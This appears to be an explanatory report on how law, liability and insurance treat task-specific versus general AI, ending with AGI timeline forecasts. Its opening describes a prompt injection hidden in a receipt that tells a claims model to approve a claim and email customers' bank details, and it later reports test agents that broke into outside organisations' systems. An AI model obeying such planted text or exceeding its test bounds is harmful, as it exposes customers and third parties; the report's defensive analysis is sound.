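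Suppose an insurer replaces its household-claims model with a general model and instructs it only to approve or reject claims. A fraudster hides a sentence in a photographed receipt, telling the model to approve the claim and email him other customers' bank details. Unlike the old model, the general model can interpret the sentence, and if it has access to email and customer records, the insurer faces a data breach that was impossible before.

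The insurer can prevent the breach without making the model less general. If a separate program accepts only "approve" or "reject" from the model and caps the payment, the fraudster can win at most one false claim, even if the hidden sentence completely fools the model.

Instructions and filters are still worth having, but companies should not assume that they fail independently. Suppose a bank's assistant receives a million hostile requests a year and its instructions fail on one in a thousand, or 1,000 requests. If a filter catches 99% of those, 10 get through. But if the disguises that fool the model also fool the filter half the time, 500 get through.

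Confinement works best when the business controls the computer the model runs on. Someone who downloads an open model can delete its instructions, switch off its filters and train away its refusals. Aguirre advises regulators to assume that people will remove any removable safeguard from a widely available model. An assessor should therefore judge such a model by everything it can do, even if its developer released it for a single job.

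## How the law treats task-specific and general systems

Legislators can write detailed rules for a system with one job, but, like assessors, they cannot list everything a general model will do. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026, therefore contains two sets of rules. One applies to AI systems based on what people use them for, and the other to models based on how general and powerful they are.

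### Two sets of rules

The EU bans a few uses of AI, such as scoring people on their social behaviour and then treating them badly in unrelated settings. It allows "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and policing, under strict conditions. AI that keeps a product safe is also high-risk if the product needs an independent safety check. For a third group, which includes chatbots, companies mainly have to tell people they are dealing with AI. Most other uses carry few duties.

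The AI Act's conditions for high-risk systems resemble the engineers' procedure for task-specific AI. They appear in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The provider, usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, must identify the foreseeable risks of the intended use, estimate them, reduce them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system against measures and error limits it chose beforehand.

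The second set of rules covers general-purpose AI models, which the Act defines as models that display "significant generality", perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can be built into many different products. The Act does not specify how much generality is significant. The European Commission, the EU's executive, decided in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that it could not list the tasks a model must be able to do. It suggests instead counting a model as general-purpose if the developer used more than 10²³ operations to train it and it can generate language, or make images or video from text.

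Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

| Category | Main duties | When the duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Do not sell or use the system | Since February 2025, with two new bans since 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | Risk management, testing, good data, documentation, human oversight | From 2 December 2027 |
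| High-risk products | The same | From 2 August 2028 |
| Chatbots and generated content | Tell people about the AI and mark its output | Since August 2026, with four extra months for marking by older systems |
| General-purpose models | Documentation, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training data | Since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |
| General-purpose models with systemic risk | All of these, plus safety evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | Since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |

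The EU had planned to apply the rules for high-risk uses in August 2026 but postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The rules for general models, which are harder to assess, are therefore in force more than a year before the rules for hiring tools.

### A hiring tool and a general model

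Suppose a company trains a program on employers' past hiring decisions and sells it to rank job applications. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* lists employment among the high-risk uses. The Act makes an exception for narrow procedural tasks, which might cover a program that only converts CVs to a standard format. But the exception never applies to systems that profile people, and ranking applicants by how well they are likely to do a job is profiling.

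The software company must therefore check whether its training data could lead to discrimination, because a program that learns from past decisions can also learn the prejudices behind them. If other data would not reveal the problem, the company may use sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, under strict safeguards. It has no duties under the rules for general-purpose models, because its program does only one job.

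An employer might instead use a leading general model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The model's developer must evaluate it for systemic risks and report serious incidents, but meeting these duties doesn't show whether the model ranks men and women fairly. The developer may not know that anyone is using it for hiring.

Wang and colleagues note that a company that changes the purpose of an AI system can legally become its provider. An employer that instructs a general assistant to rank applicants could therefore take on the software company's duties, but with much less information about the training data. The developer has to give documentation to companies that build on its model, but Article 25 of the Act does not require it to help an employer who ignores its clear ban on high-risk uses of the assistant.

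According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the employer becomes responsible for the underlying model only if adapting it uses more than a third of the original training compute. In this example, the limit would be about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, far more than an employer would need to adapt a model for hiring.

The two systems can also have different supervisors. If the developer of a general model sells its own hiring tool, the Commission's AI Office normally supervises both the tool and the model. If another company builds the tool, a national authority supervises it.

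Neither hiring system has to meet the high-risk rules before 2 December 2027, although discrimination and data-protection law already apply. After that date, a company can keep selling a tool that was already lawfully on the market, and the tool stays exempt from the high-risk rules unless its design changes significantly. The exemption could last for years for a fixed ranking program, but it may be much shorter for a tool built on a general model if replacing the model with a newer one counts as a significant change.

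### What training compute measures

For a typical language model, the number of training operations is roughly

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here N is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable values, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the limit for systemic risk. With 17 trillion tokens, training takes about 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations and the model falls under the stricter rules, although the two models would probably have very similar abilities.

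This number is useful because developers can calculate it before training begins. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵. A test of the finished model's abilities would come much later, and developers could dispute the result.

But compute measures how much training a model received, not the range of things it can do. The European Commission gives the example of a model that transcribes speech. If it was trained with 10²⁴ operations, it would pass both parts of the Commission's test, because it produces text and exceeds 10²³ operations, but the Commission would not count it as general-purpose because it can only transcribe. A chess program trained with the same compute fails the test because it generates no language. The Commission therefore still has to look at what a model can do, which the threshold was meant to avoid. The lower threshold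 was also hard to choose. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* notes that the draft guidelines had put it at 10²², a tenth of the final figure.

The higher threshold dates from 2023 and has the same weakness as Aguirre's proposed limit, because training keeps getting more efficient. At the rate he cites for image recognition, a developer in 2026 could match a 2023 model trained with 10²⁵ operations using about 6 × 10²³. If the aim is to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability, the threshold should therefore fall over time.

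However, the Act defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models, which keep improving. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the 10²⁵ threshold within months. They cannot all be among the most advanced, so by this standard the threshold should rise, and no single number can serve both purposes.

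Under the Act, a developer whose model is above the threshold can try to show that it falls short of the most advanced models, but cannot argue that safeguards make a very capable model exempt. The Commission can add a model below the threshold to the list, but only if someone has noticed its capabilities. It can also change the threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that a review of the threshold was among the year's priorities, but Bertuzzi found two months later that the Commission had not committed to an update.

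Training compute also does not account for improvements that need no further training, such as better-worded instructions. A more serious gap is that biological design tools, one of the most dangerous kinds of task-specific AI, can fall outside both the Act's rules for general-purpose models and its rules for high-risk uses. A program that only designs genomes is not a general-purpose model, because it generates no language and does one kind of work, and designing genomes is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

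### Rules for uses or rules for models

Wang and colleagues argue that regulators should generally target what people do with AI and the effects it has. A compute limit could burden a harmless climate model while missing a program that spreads false information but needs little compute. Such a limit also gives companies a reason to design around it. The researchers compare this incentive to the one created by EU legislation on crops altered with recombinant DNA technology. Seed producers used chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations, to produce crops with similar commercial traits that the rules did not cover. An AI developer could likewise stop training just below a limit of 10²⁵ operations.

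In hiring, the law should require the same fairness from a small program as from a frontier model, because an unfair rejection does the applicant the same harm whichever system made the decision.

But a rule about uses cannot apply to a model before it has a use. If a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, waiting until someone tried would be too late. Wang and colleagues accept this and would allow rules for a technology itself as a last resort, only when rules about uses are impractical, the danger is severe and plausibly comes from the technology, and the benefits of regulation outweigh its costs. A requirement to test whether the most capable models can help people make weapons could meet these conditions. Compute is a reasonable basis for choosing which models to test first, but how strictly to regulate them should then depend on the results.

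The EU's new bans regulate general systems in another way, by specifying a harm and requiring safeguards against it. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not sell AI systems designed to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or sexual abuse images of children. The bans also cover a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make such images with it and the company has not taken reasonable precautions. This approach needs no compute threshold, but it works only for harms that legislators already know about.

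### The Commission's first cases

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to investigate developers of general-purpose models and fine them up to 3% of yearly worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion. The Commission can also evaluate models itself and restrict their sale.

Its first major cases may concern the agents that broke into other organisations' systems during tests by OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin in December 2026 or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it had asked both companies for information and was assessing their replies. It has not found that either company broke the law.

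The Act may not apply to these tests. Lawyers dispute its reach, as Constantin (2026) reported in October in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and the companies could argue that this exemption covers their tests.

The exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a deliberate trial outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data on how a system performs its intended purpose. The agents' test does not fit that definition well, because it was meant to stay in a simulation and the agents reached real organisations by accident.

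The Commission has better arguments. If a model was already on sale in the EU when the test took place, the exemption for work before release would not cover it. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life also begins with the start of its main training run, and developers should assess systemic risks throughout that life. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

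A broad exemption would let a developer run a very capable agent for months before release without the Act applying. Yet the agent could attack a company's network just as easily during a test as after release.

### California's SB 53

California regulates general models much more narrowly. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most of its duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, defined as the risk of a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

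Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size. But SB 53 is clearer than the EU's Act about the internal use of models, because large developers must also summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from that use.

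SB 53 does not list high-risk uses. A hiring tool in California falls under employment and civil-rights rules instead, whatever kind of model it uses.

### Who pays for an agent's deals

Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 specifies who pays when an agent agrees to a bad price. Courts mostly apply older law and have treated AI systems as tools of the businesses that use them. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, but the opposite rule would be hard to defend because a chatbot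 has no money to pay a customer.

Programs can also make binding contracts. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, allows two programs to form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. A shop like the one Claudius ran would therefore usually have to honour a sale below cost. Courts generally do not enforce deals obtained by fraud, so a customer who won the discount with forged documents would have a much weaker claim.

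Obvious mistakes by an agent are harder to deal with. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a technical fault led trading programs to exchange cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market price. Courts may cancel a contract if one side knew that the other was making a fundamental mistake, but the law does not treat a program as knowing anything. Singapore's Court of Appeal therefore looked at what the programmer knew when writing the program, and upheld the trades. The judges stressed that these programs always gave the same output for the same input. This approach may not work for a general agent, which has no such fixed rules and whose developer may never have considered the kind of deal it makes.

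The owner's permission may not be enough to let an AI agent trade. In March 2026, a US federal judge ordered the AI company Perplexity to stop its shopping agent from entering customers' password-protected Amazon accounts. The customers had agreed to this, but Amazon had not. An appeals court put the order on hold within days.

When AI injures someone or damages property, product liability may apply. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that goes on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology makes this too difficult to prove, a court can presume a defect if one seems likely. The directive does not cover purely financial losses. A family could claim if a faulty care robot injured a relative, but a company whose AI agent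 overpaid for a warehouse would have to rely on its contract with the agent's supplier or on other national law.

General models make it harder to hold a developer responsible. Wang and colleagues point out that liability usually depends on whether a company could have foreseen the harm, and that courts do not blame telephone makers for crimes planned by phone. The supplier of a part is normally liable only if the part itself is defective or the supplier helped to build it into the product. Engineers can often tell whether a part such as a brake or a battery failed. But once a company has trained a general model further and added its own instructions, it may be impossible to separate the developer's contribution from the company's.

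Developers of task-specific systems have a harder time denying responsibility than developers of general ones. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a man who had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software sued the company for discrimination. A US federal judge ruled in 2024 that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers, because they had allegedly delegated part of their candidate screening to it. In 2025 she allowed the age-discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over. The court has not decided whether the software discriminated. But Workday sells the software for hiring, so it can hardly argue that it did not expect that use, whereas the developer of a general model might be able to.

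## How insurers use the distinction

Companies that may have to pay for an AI system's mistakes usually want insurance, so insurers have to price the risk of those mistakes. If the difference between task-specific and general AI matters to insurers, it should show up in their premiums and policy wording.

### What an insurer needs to set a price

An insurer needs to know the number of exposures, meaning the units that can produce a loss, such as miles driven. It also needs to know how often each unit produces a loss and how large the average loss is. Multiplying these three numbers gives the expected claims. The insurer must also know whether the losses are independent, because this determines how much capital it must hold for a bad year.

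Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, and each has a 1% chance per year of an AI failure that costs €100,000. The expected claims are €1 million, or €1,000 per company. The insurer must also be able to survive the kind of year that comes once in 200 years, and the capital it sets aside for this costs it 8% a year. The price per company, before expenses and profit, then depends on how many companies share a model whose faults affect all its users at once:

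| Models behind the 1,000 companies | Claims in a one-in-200 year | Capital beyond expected claims | Price per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each | €1.9 million | €0.9 million | €1,072 |
| Ten models, each used by 100 companies | €10 million | €9 million | €1,720 |
| One model for all | €100 million | €99 million | €8,920 |

The average loss is the same in every row. The last price is about eight times the first only because the insurer must hold so much more capital.

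Insurers have more data for estimating losses from task-specific systems than from general ones. An insurer of driverless taxis can count miles, take the crash rate from public reports and estimate the cost of an injury from decades of motor claims. A bad update can affect the whole fleet, but the insurer knows whose fleet it is and can cap its payout to that company.

With a general model, it is unclear how to count exposures, because a million requests might be for jokes or for legal drafts. Past losses from one use reveal little about another, and developers replace their models every few months. An insurer would once have treated a law firm, a hospital and a retailer as independent risks, but all three may depend on the same model.

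The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, surveyed its members about AI in mid-2025. Many of the 144 respondents found the questions hard to answer, because insurers often don't know whether a customer uses AI and have few claims to learn from. The survey rated possible losses for overall impact on a scale up to 25. Wrong advice to clients of professional firms, which widely use language models, scored 10.7, while an injury to a passenger in a self-driving car scored 8.2.

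Of those who answered about self-driving cars, 27% thought the risk management was inadequate, compared with 11% for professional advice. This is odd because Waymo's crash record is far better evidence of safety than anything a law firm could show for its chatbot. But the percentages fit a group of about eleven people, so the 27% probably represents three underwriters.

### Allianz's five concerns

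In its 2018 report, Allianz listed five areas of concern about strong AI, by which it mainly meant systems with human-like general ability:

- **Software accessibility.** Open code lets outsiders, including insurers, inspect a system, but it also lets criminals misuse it.
- **Safety.** Developers racing to market may not test a system in conditions close to the real world.
- **Accountability.** People need to be able to review how a system reached a decision, partly because it can learn prejudices from its training data.
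- **Liability.** The law holds manufacturers responsible for defects, but it may not identify anyone responsible when a system without a defect misjudges a situation.
- **Ethics.** Some decisions have no agreed best answer, such as whether a car should sacrifice its passenger to save three pedestrians.

Allianz's examples show that all of these problems can occur without strong AI. One example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post racist messages within a day of its launch in 2016.

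The hacking incidents of 2026 supported the concern about safety, since they came from AI agents during tests that were connected to the real internet. Accountability has become a practical problem for insurers, who often cannot establish whether AI contributed to a loss. The ethical dilemmas of driverless cars have been less prominent, and the vehicle claims Allianz described in 2026 concern safety systems that allegedly didn't work.

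To deal with liability, Allianz suggested an expert agency that would certify AI systems. Companies selling certified systems would face limited liability for harm. Those selling uncertified ones would be strictly liable, and a victim could recover the full loss from any of them. No such agency exists in the EU or the United States, although private companies have started to offer something similar to businesses that want insurance.

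### Who pays, and how losses add up

Allianz expected liability to move from users to manufacturers. Motor insurance is based on the assumption that a car's owner is liable for driving mistakes, which makes little sense if nobody is driving. Allianz predicted that motor insurers would increasingly recover their costs from carmakers and software companies, and that compulsory motor cover would expand to include faults in the vehicle.

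This is partly happening for task-specific products. The EU's new product liability rules cover software, and the claims Allianz is tracking include one from a truck crash victim who alleges that a driver-assistance system failed to detect a vehicle in its blind spot. But in August 2026, Allianz still listed clear liability frameworks among the things driverless cars need to succeed.

The same may not be true of general models. A business that adapts one to its own purposes will often be the easiest party to sue, because it chose how to use the model and dealt with the customer.

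Allianz also warned that losses could accumulate unexpectedly if the same programming error repeated on many machines, or many times on one machine. Its 2018 summary gives an estimate of $850 million for a half-day outage at a cloud provider serving 50,000 companies. That is an average of $17,000 per company, which most could afford, but an insurer that covered all of them would owe the whole sum at once.

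Michael Bruch, who spoke for Allianz about strong AI in 2018, repeated the warning in November 2026. "An issue with one model could become a worldwide issue," he said, as quoted in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026). The losses Hinton describes are smaller. In one, an outage disabled a large retailer's supply-chain platform, including the AI it used for forecasting and warehouse work. Staff switched to paper and picked the wrong products. Losses from a widely shared model could add up to a worldwide problem, but claims data do not yet show how likely that is.

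### Growing concern, few confirmed claims

Businesses have become much more worried about AI. Allianz Commercial's *Allianz Risk Barometer* (2026) asked 3,338 customers, brokers, underwriters and other risk specialists in 97 countries to name up to three main business risks. AI ranked second with 32% of responses, up from tenth with 10% the year before.

Part of that jump may come from renaming the category. The 2025 survey called it "New technologies" and gave AI as an example, so people worried about chatbots might not have thought to look there. The new category also combines liability, misinformation and trouble introducing AI into a business, so it is unclear which kind of system respondents had in mind. Nearly half of them still thought AI brought their industry more benefits than risks, and only a fifth thought the opposite.

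In July 2026, Allianz's *AI Risk* reported few claims with clearly confirmed AI losses and a large "grey area" in which AI probably played a part but nobody could prove it. For example, a fraudster may have used AI to write a convincing email, but the email rarely shows this. Hinton adds that employees use public AI tools without approval or records, and that most insurers have no system for tracking AI claims.

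Allianz published a fuller report on 19 November. According to the press release, carried in LiveNews.co.nz's *Allianz* (2026), AI would not rank among the top 20 causes of loss for commercial insurers. The report sorts losses by the part that AI played:

| Type of loss | AI's part | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | AI is the main cause | A driver-assistance system allegedly misses a vehicle |
| Related | AI is a material factor in a wider failure | Investors sue over exaggerated claims about a company's AI |
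| Accelerated | AI helps a criminal | A fake video call costs the engineering firm Arup £20 million |
| Dependency | Reliance on AI makes another event worse | A retailer cannot run its warehouses normally during an outage |

Only direct losses can be used to measure how often AI systems fail. The fastest-growing group of lawsuits in the report is of the second type. Investors filed 22 AI-related class actions in the United States in the first eight months of 2026, about twice the pace of 2025, when they filed 16 all year. Many of these cases concern what executives said about AI, and a company can exaggerate its AI whether the system works well or badly.

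The sums are also uncertain. According to the text on LiveNews.co.nz, cases such as the vehicle accidents and investor lawsuits could lead to total industry losses of around $100 million, but Hinton reads this as about $100 million per case.

Allianz calls the confirmed losses the "tip of the iceberg". That may be true, but it is hard to test, because confirmed claims could be scarce whether hidden losses are many or few. Allianz also sells insurance and risk advice, so it benefits when businesses worry about AI. Its statement that AI is outside the top 20 is more convincing, since it gives customers a reason to worry less. The report also cites MIT researchers' count of reported AI incidents, which rose from 179 in 2023 to 453 in 2025. Without data on how much people used AI, the count cannot show whether AI became more or less dangerous per use.

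### From silence to exclusions

Until recently, most business policies did not mention AI, so insurers covered its mistakes like any others. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, compares this "silent AI" to the hacking losses that insurers had to cover twenty years ago under policies not priced for them. Insurers then excluded those losses and sold separate cyber insurance.

The same process began for AI in January 2026, when new standard forms from Verisk's Insurance Services Office (ISO) took effect. Many American insurers base their general liability policies on ISO's wording. These policies cover injuries, property damage and certain other harms, such as defamation. Insurers can choose among three exclusions for generative AI. One removes all of this cover, another removes only the cover for defamation and similar harms, and the third applies to separate policies for products and finished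 work.

The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) defines generative AI as a system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". The broadest exclusion applies to any injury or damage "arising out of" such a system. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) gives the example of a builder who uses AI for only one estimate on a job. If that estimate contributes to a later accident, the insurer could refuse the whole claim.

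Insurers adopted such exclusions quickly. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that by April, W.R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed to use ISO's forms or their own versions. Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors, counted 4,078 state-level filing records by the end of July, of which 2,369 were in force. An insurer that files one form in 40 states could account for 40 of these records, whether it attaches the form to thousands of policies or to none, so the figures don't show how many policies carry an exclusion.

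Berkley wrote a much broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional firms. Berkley calls it "absolute", according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). In April, the lawyer Jonathan Hopkins showed Lloyd's insurers similar wording that extends to AI used by "any person or entity". Under the text in *AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026), a firm could lose cover for failing to notice that a document it received was AI-generated, or for a promise made by its own chatbot.

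### Cover written for AI

Some insurers now cover generative AI risks that others exclude. Testudo, a specialist that works with Lloyd's insurers, designed a policy for businesses that use other companies' generative AI. According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the policy covers financial loss from wrong outputs, copyright infringement and defamation, injury, property damage, and accidental disclosure of data. It is a "claims-made" policy, so it covers claims that arrive while it is in force, even if the mistake happened earlier.

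Testudo planned to exclude companies that develop generative AI or customise a general model to build a product. These are the companies where a single fault could affect the most customers. Testudo says other technology policies already cover them. Even with the policy limited to users, losses could still be correlated, because a thousand insured users could share one developer's model.

Published limits are small next to the losses that a widely used model could cause. AgentInsured, an anonymous and therefore weak source, lists a maximum of $9.25 million per customer for Testudo and $25 million or more for Armilla, another specialist at Lloyd's. It also reports that Beazley and QBE cap AI-related payments at about 10% of the total limit in their cyber policies, so a company with $10 million of cyber cover would get at most about $1 million for an AI loss. Prices are harder to find than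 limits because insurers usually quote for this cover case by case.

Separate policies can also leave gaps in coverage. If a company's AI assistant rejects job applicants unfairly, leaks their data and gives clients bad advice, three different policies may be involved. Fenwick, a law firm, warns that insurers are narrowing each of these independently, so a customer may have no coverage for a particular loss. Rosanes reported in August that American contractors had no replacement coverage on the "admitted" market, where state regulators oversee insurers' policy forms and prices. Law firms and brokers earn fees from helping customers with such gaps, but anyone can check the warning by comparing the policies.

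### Testing agents before insuring them

Without past claims, an insurer can try to estimate how often a system fails by testing it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that raised $15 million in 2025, wants to insure, audit and certify AI agents, according to Fortune (2025). Its investors include a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells the models behind many agents.

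ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents that talk to customers, obtained AIUC's certificate, AIUC-1, and with it insurance for the agents' actions. The agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, with scenarios based on real failures such as invented facts and prompt injection. The certification is a private version of the one Allianz proposed in 2018, but certified companies get access to insurance instead of limited liability.

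There are about 417 tests per category. An agent that passed all 417 could still have a true failure rate as high as 0.7% on that kind of test. Because the tests are harder than ordinary calls, the failure rate does not convert directly into expected claims. The tests also provide little information about severity, which depends on whether an agent can issue refunds or only answer questions. An agent would need new tests if its underlying model changed, even if its voice stayed the same.

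AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, says in Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* that leading insurers are "so confident" in the certificate that they offer cover to those who earn it. He has an interest in saying so. A company that earns money from both certificates and insurance also has a reason to certify its customers, although this matters less if it bears part of the losses when their agents fail. Comparing claims involving certified and uncertified agents over several years would provide better evidence.

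### What the wordings depend on

None of these exclusions or policies separates task-specific AI from general AI. Gale (2025), in *AI definitions a challenge for liability insurers' exclusions*, found that insurers disagreed even about what AI is. One insurer, Frederick Mutual, defined it as "anything that uses artificial intelligence". Verisk told Gale that it limited its exclusions to generative AI because businesses have used other kinds for decades, while its customers thought generative AI presented unique risks. The line therefore falls roughly between systems familiar and unfamiliar to insurers.

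This line can produce strange results. Lyons describes an AI camera system that wrongly passes a whole run of defective products, leading to thousands of identical claims. A factory could use a program trained only to spot defects, or it could show photographs of the products to a general model. The table shows how the definitions seem to apply to both, and to a protein design tool:

| System | Kind | ISO's generative AI | A broad definition like Berkley's |
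|---|---|---|---|
| Program trained only to spot defects | Task-specific | Probably not | Yes |
| General model asked to spot defects | General | Yes | Yes |
| Protein design tool | Task-specific | Probably | Yes |

If both factory systems pass the same faulty products, and those products injure the same customers, an insurer using ISO's broadest form could probably refuse only the claims against the factory with the general model. This is uncertain because ISO does not define "responses", and a court might decide that "pass" is one. The broad definition covers any system that infers predictions or decisions from its input, so an insurer using it could refuse the claims against both factories.

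Autonomy matters little in the definitions of AI. The EU's AI Act refers to systems with "varying levels of autonomy", but the specimen definition Hopkins presented omits those words. An exclusion based on that specimen would treat a program that suggests a price the same way as an agent that pays it.

Hopkins suggests more useful questions for insurers to ask their customers, including who checks the system's output, what qualifications that person has, what training users receive, and how contracts divide the losses. The answers would help an insurer price a general model confined to one supervised job almost as if it were task-specific. But the list leaves out which company's model the system runs on. An insurer that knew this could turn away some users of the most popular model. In the example of 1,000 companies, spreading the insurer's customers across ten models would cut the price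 from €8,920 to €1,720.

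## When general systems will arrive

Most insurance policies last a year, so an insurer can see what the next models do before it writes new terms. A government drafting a law, or a bank rebuilding the checks on its payments, has to plan several years ahead. Forecasters survey experts, extend trends in test results, or model how far AI will speed up its own development. Their dates for the arrival of general systems run from 2027 to the next century, partly because they disagree and partly because they are predicting different events.

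### Asking experts

In 2018 Allianz told its customers to expect strong AI, meaning machines as skilful and flexible as people, on the market "around 2040". It took the date from *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a survey that the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. They asked respondents by what year they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, assuming that science continued without major disruption. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. Allianz quoted only the 2040 figure, so its readers could not tell that the typical respondent thought a later date just as likely as an earlier one.

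The sample was also small and unusual. Of the 549 people Müller and Bostrom invited, 170 replied, and 115 of them had attended conferences on the theory of AI or on AGI. The 29 who replied from a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors gave a median date of 2050.

Katja Grace and colleagues ran a much larger survey in 2023, with 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked some of them when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and the corresponding date was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the second milestone should not come later than the first, yet the wording alone moved the date by 69 years. The forecast for tasks had been 2060 in a survey only a year earlier.

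The Forecasting Research Institute tries to get better forecasts by questioning the same people repeatedly. Its *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events. In April and May 2026 the institute asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the superforecasters put the probability of its happening at 80%. Half of that probability falls by 2047, so they gave AI only a 40% chance of reaching the milestone by then.

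Nobody can check a forecast for 2047 yet, but the panel also forecast when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The best system at the time managed tasks of about an hour and a half. The median expert gave even odds of reaching eight hours by 2030, the superforecasters by 2028 and the public by 2037. GPT-6 Astra, released that September, has a 50% time horizon of about 40 hours. If its 80% horizon is a fifth as long, as METR found for earlier models, it is about eight hours, and AI reached the experts' 2030 milestone roughly four months after they answered. METR has changed its tasks since then, so the comparison is rough, but the experts' forecast appears to have been off by more than a few months.

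Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but he found that his own forecasts had also underestimated progress.

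This is a good reason to distrust the panel's short-range answers, but a weaker reason to bring the 2047 date forward by the same proportion. The long-range question covers every non-physical occupation, so the date depends on the hardest one, and we may learn little about that one from fast progress in programming.

### Extending the trend

A trend at least gives a date that others can recompute. Suppose a general system would need to do a piece of work that takes a person a year, or about 2,000 hours. If H₀ is today's time horizon, H₁ the target and d the doubling time, the wait is

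$$T = d \, \log_2\!\left(\frac{H_1}{H_0}\right)$$

Going from 40 hours to 2,000 is a fiftyfold increase, or 5.6 doublings. At the recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, that would take 20 months from Astra's release, until May 2028. At the older rate of one every seven months, it would take 40 months, until January 2030.

The starting point matters less than one might expect, because a much shorter starting horizon adds only a few doublings. The second row below uses an 80% horizon of eight hours. The third uses Ramez Naam's estimate that horizons on real work are 33 times shorter than on METR-style tasks, and assumes that they grow at the same rate.

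| Starting point | Doublings to 2,000 hours | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success on test tasks | 5.6 | 20 months | 40 months |
| 80% success on test tasks | 8.0 | 29 months | 56 months |
| 50% success on real work | 10.7 | 38 months | 75 months |

Even the slowest of these gives December 2032, well before the panel's dates. By the same calculation, the 2.3-fold measurement error that ErnestScribbler considered would shift the first result by only about four months.

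This assumes that the doubling continues and that each doubling is about as hard as the last. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty did not rise that steadily at the short end of METR's scale, and nobody has measured how it rises between 40-hour and 2,000-hour tasks. To time a 2,000-hour task in its usual way, METR would have to employ about four people for a year each.

It is also unclear how long a horizon would be enough. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had used time horizons to predict when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools, but in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) they doubted whether any finite horizon marks that point. Programming tasks that a test can check may not require the judgement an engineer needs in a difficult meeting, even if the tasks take a thousand hours.

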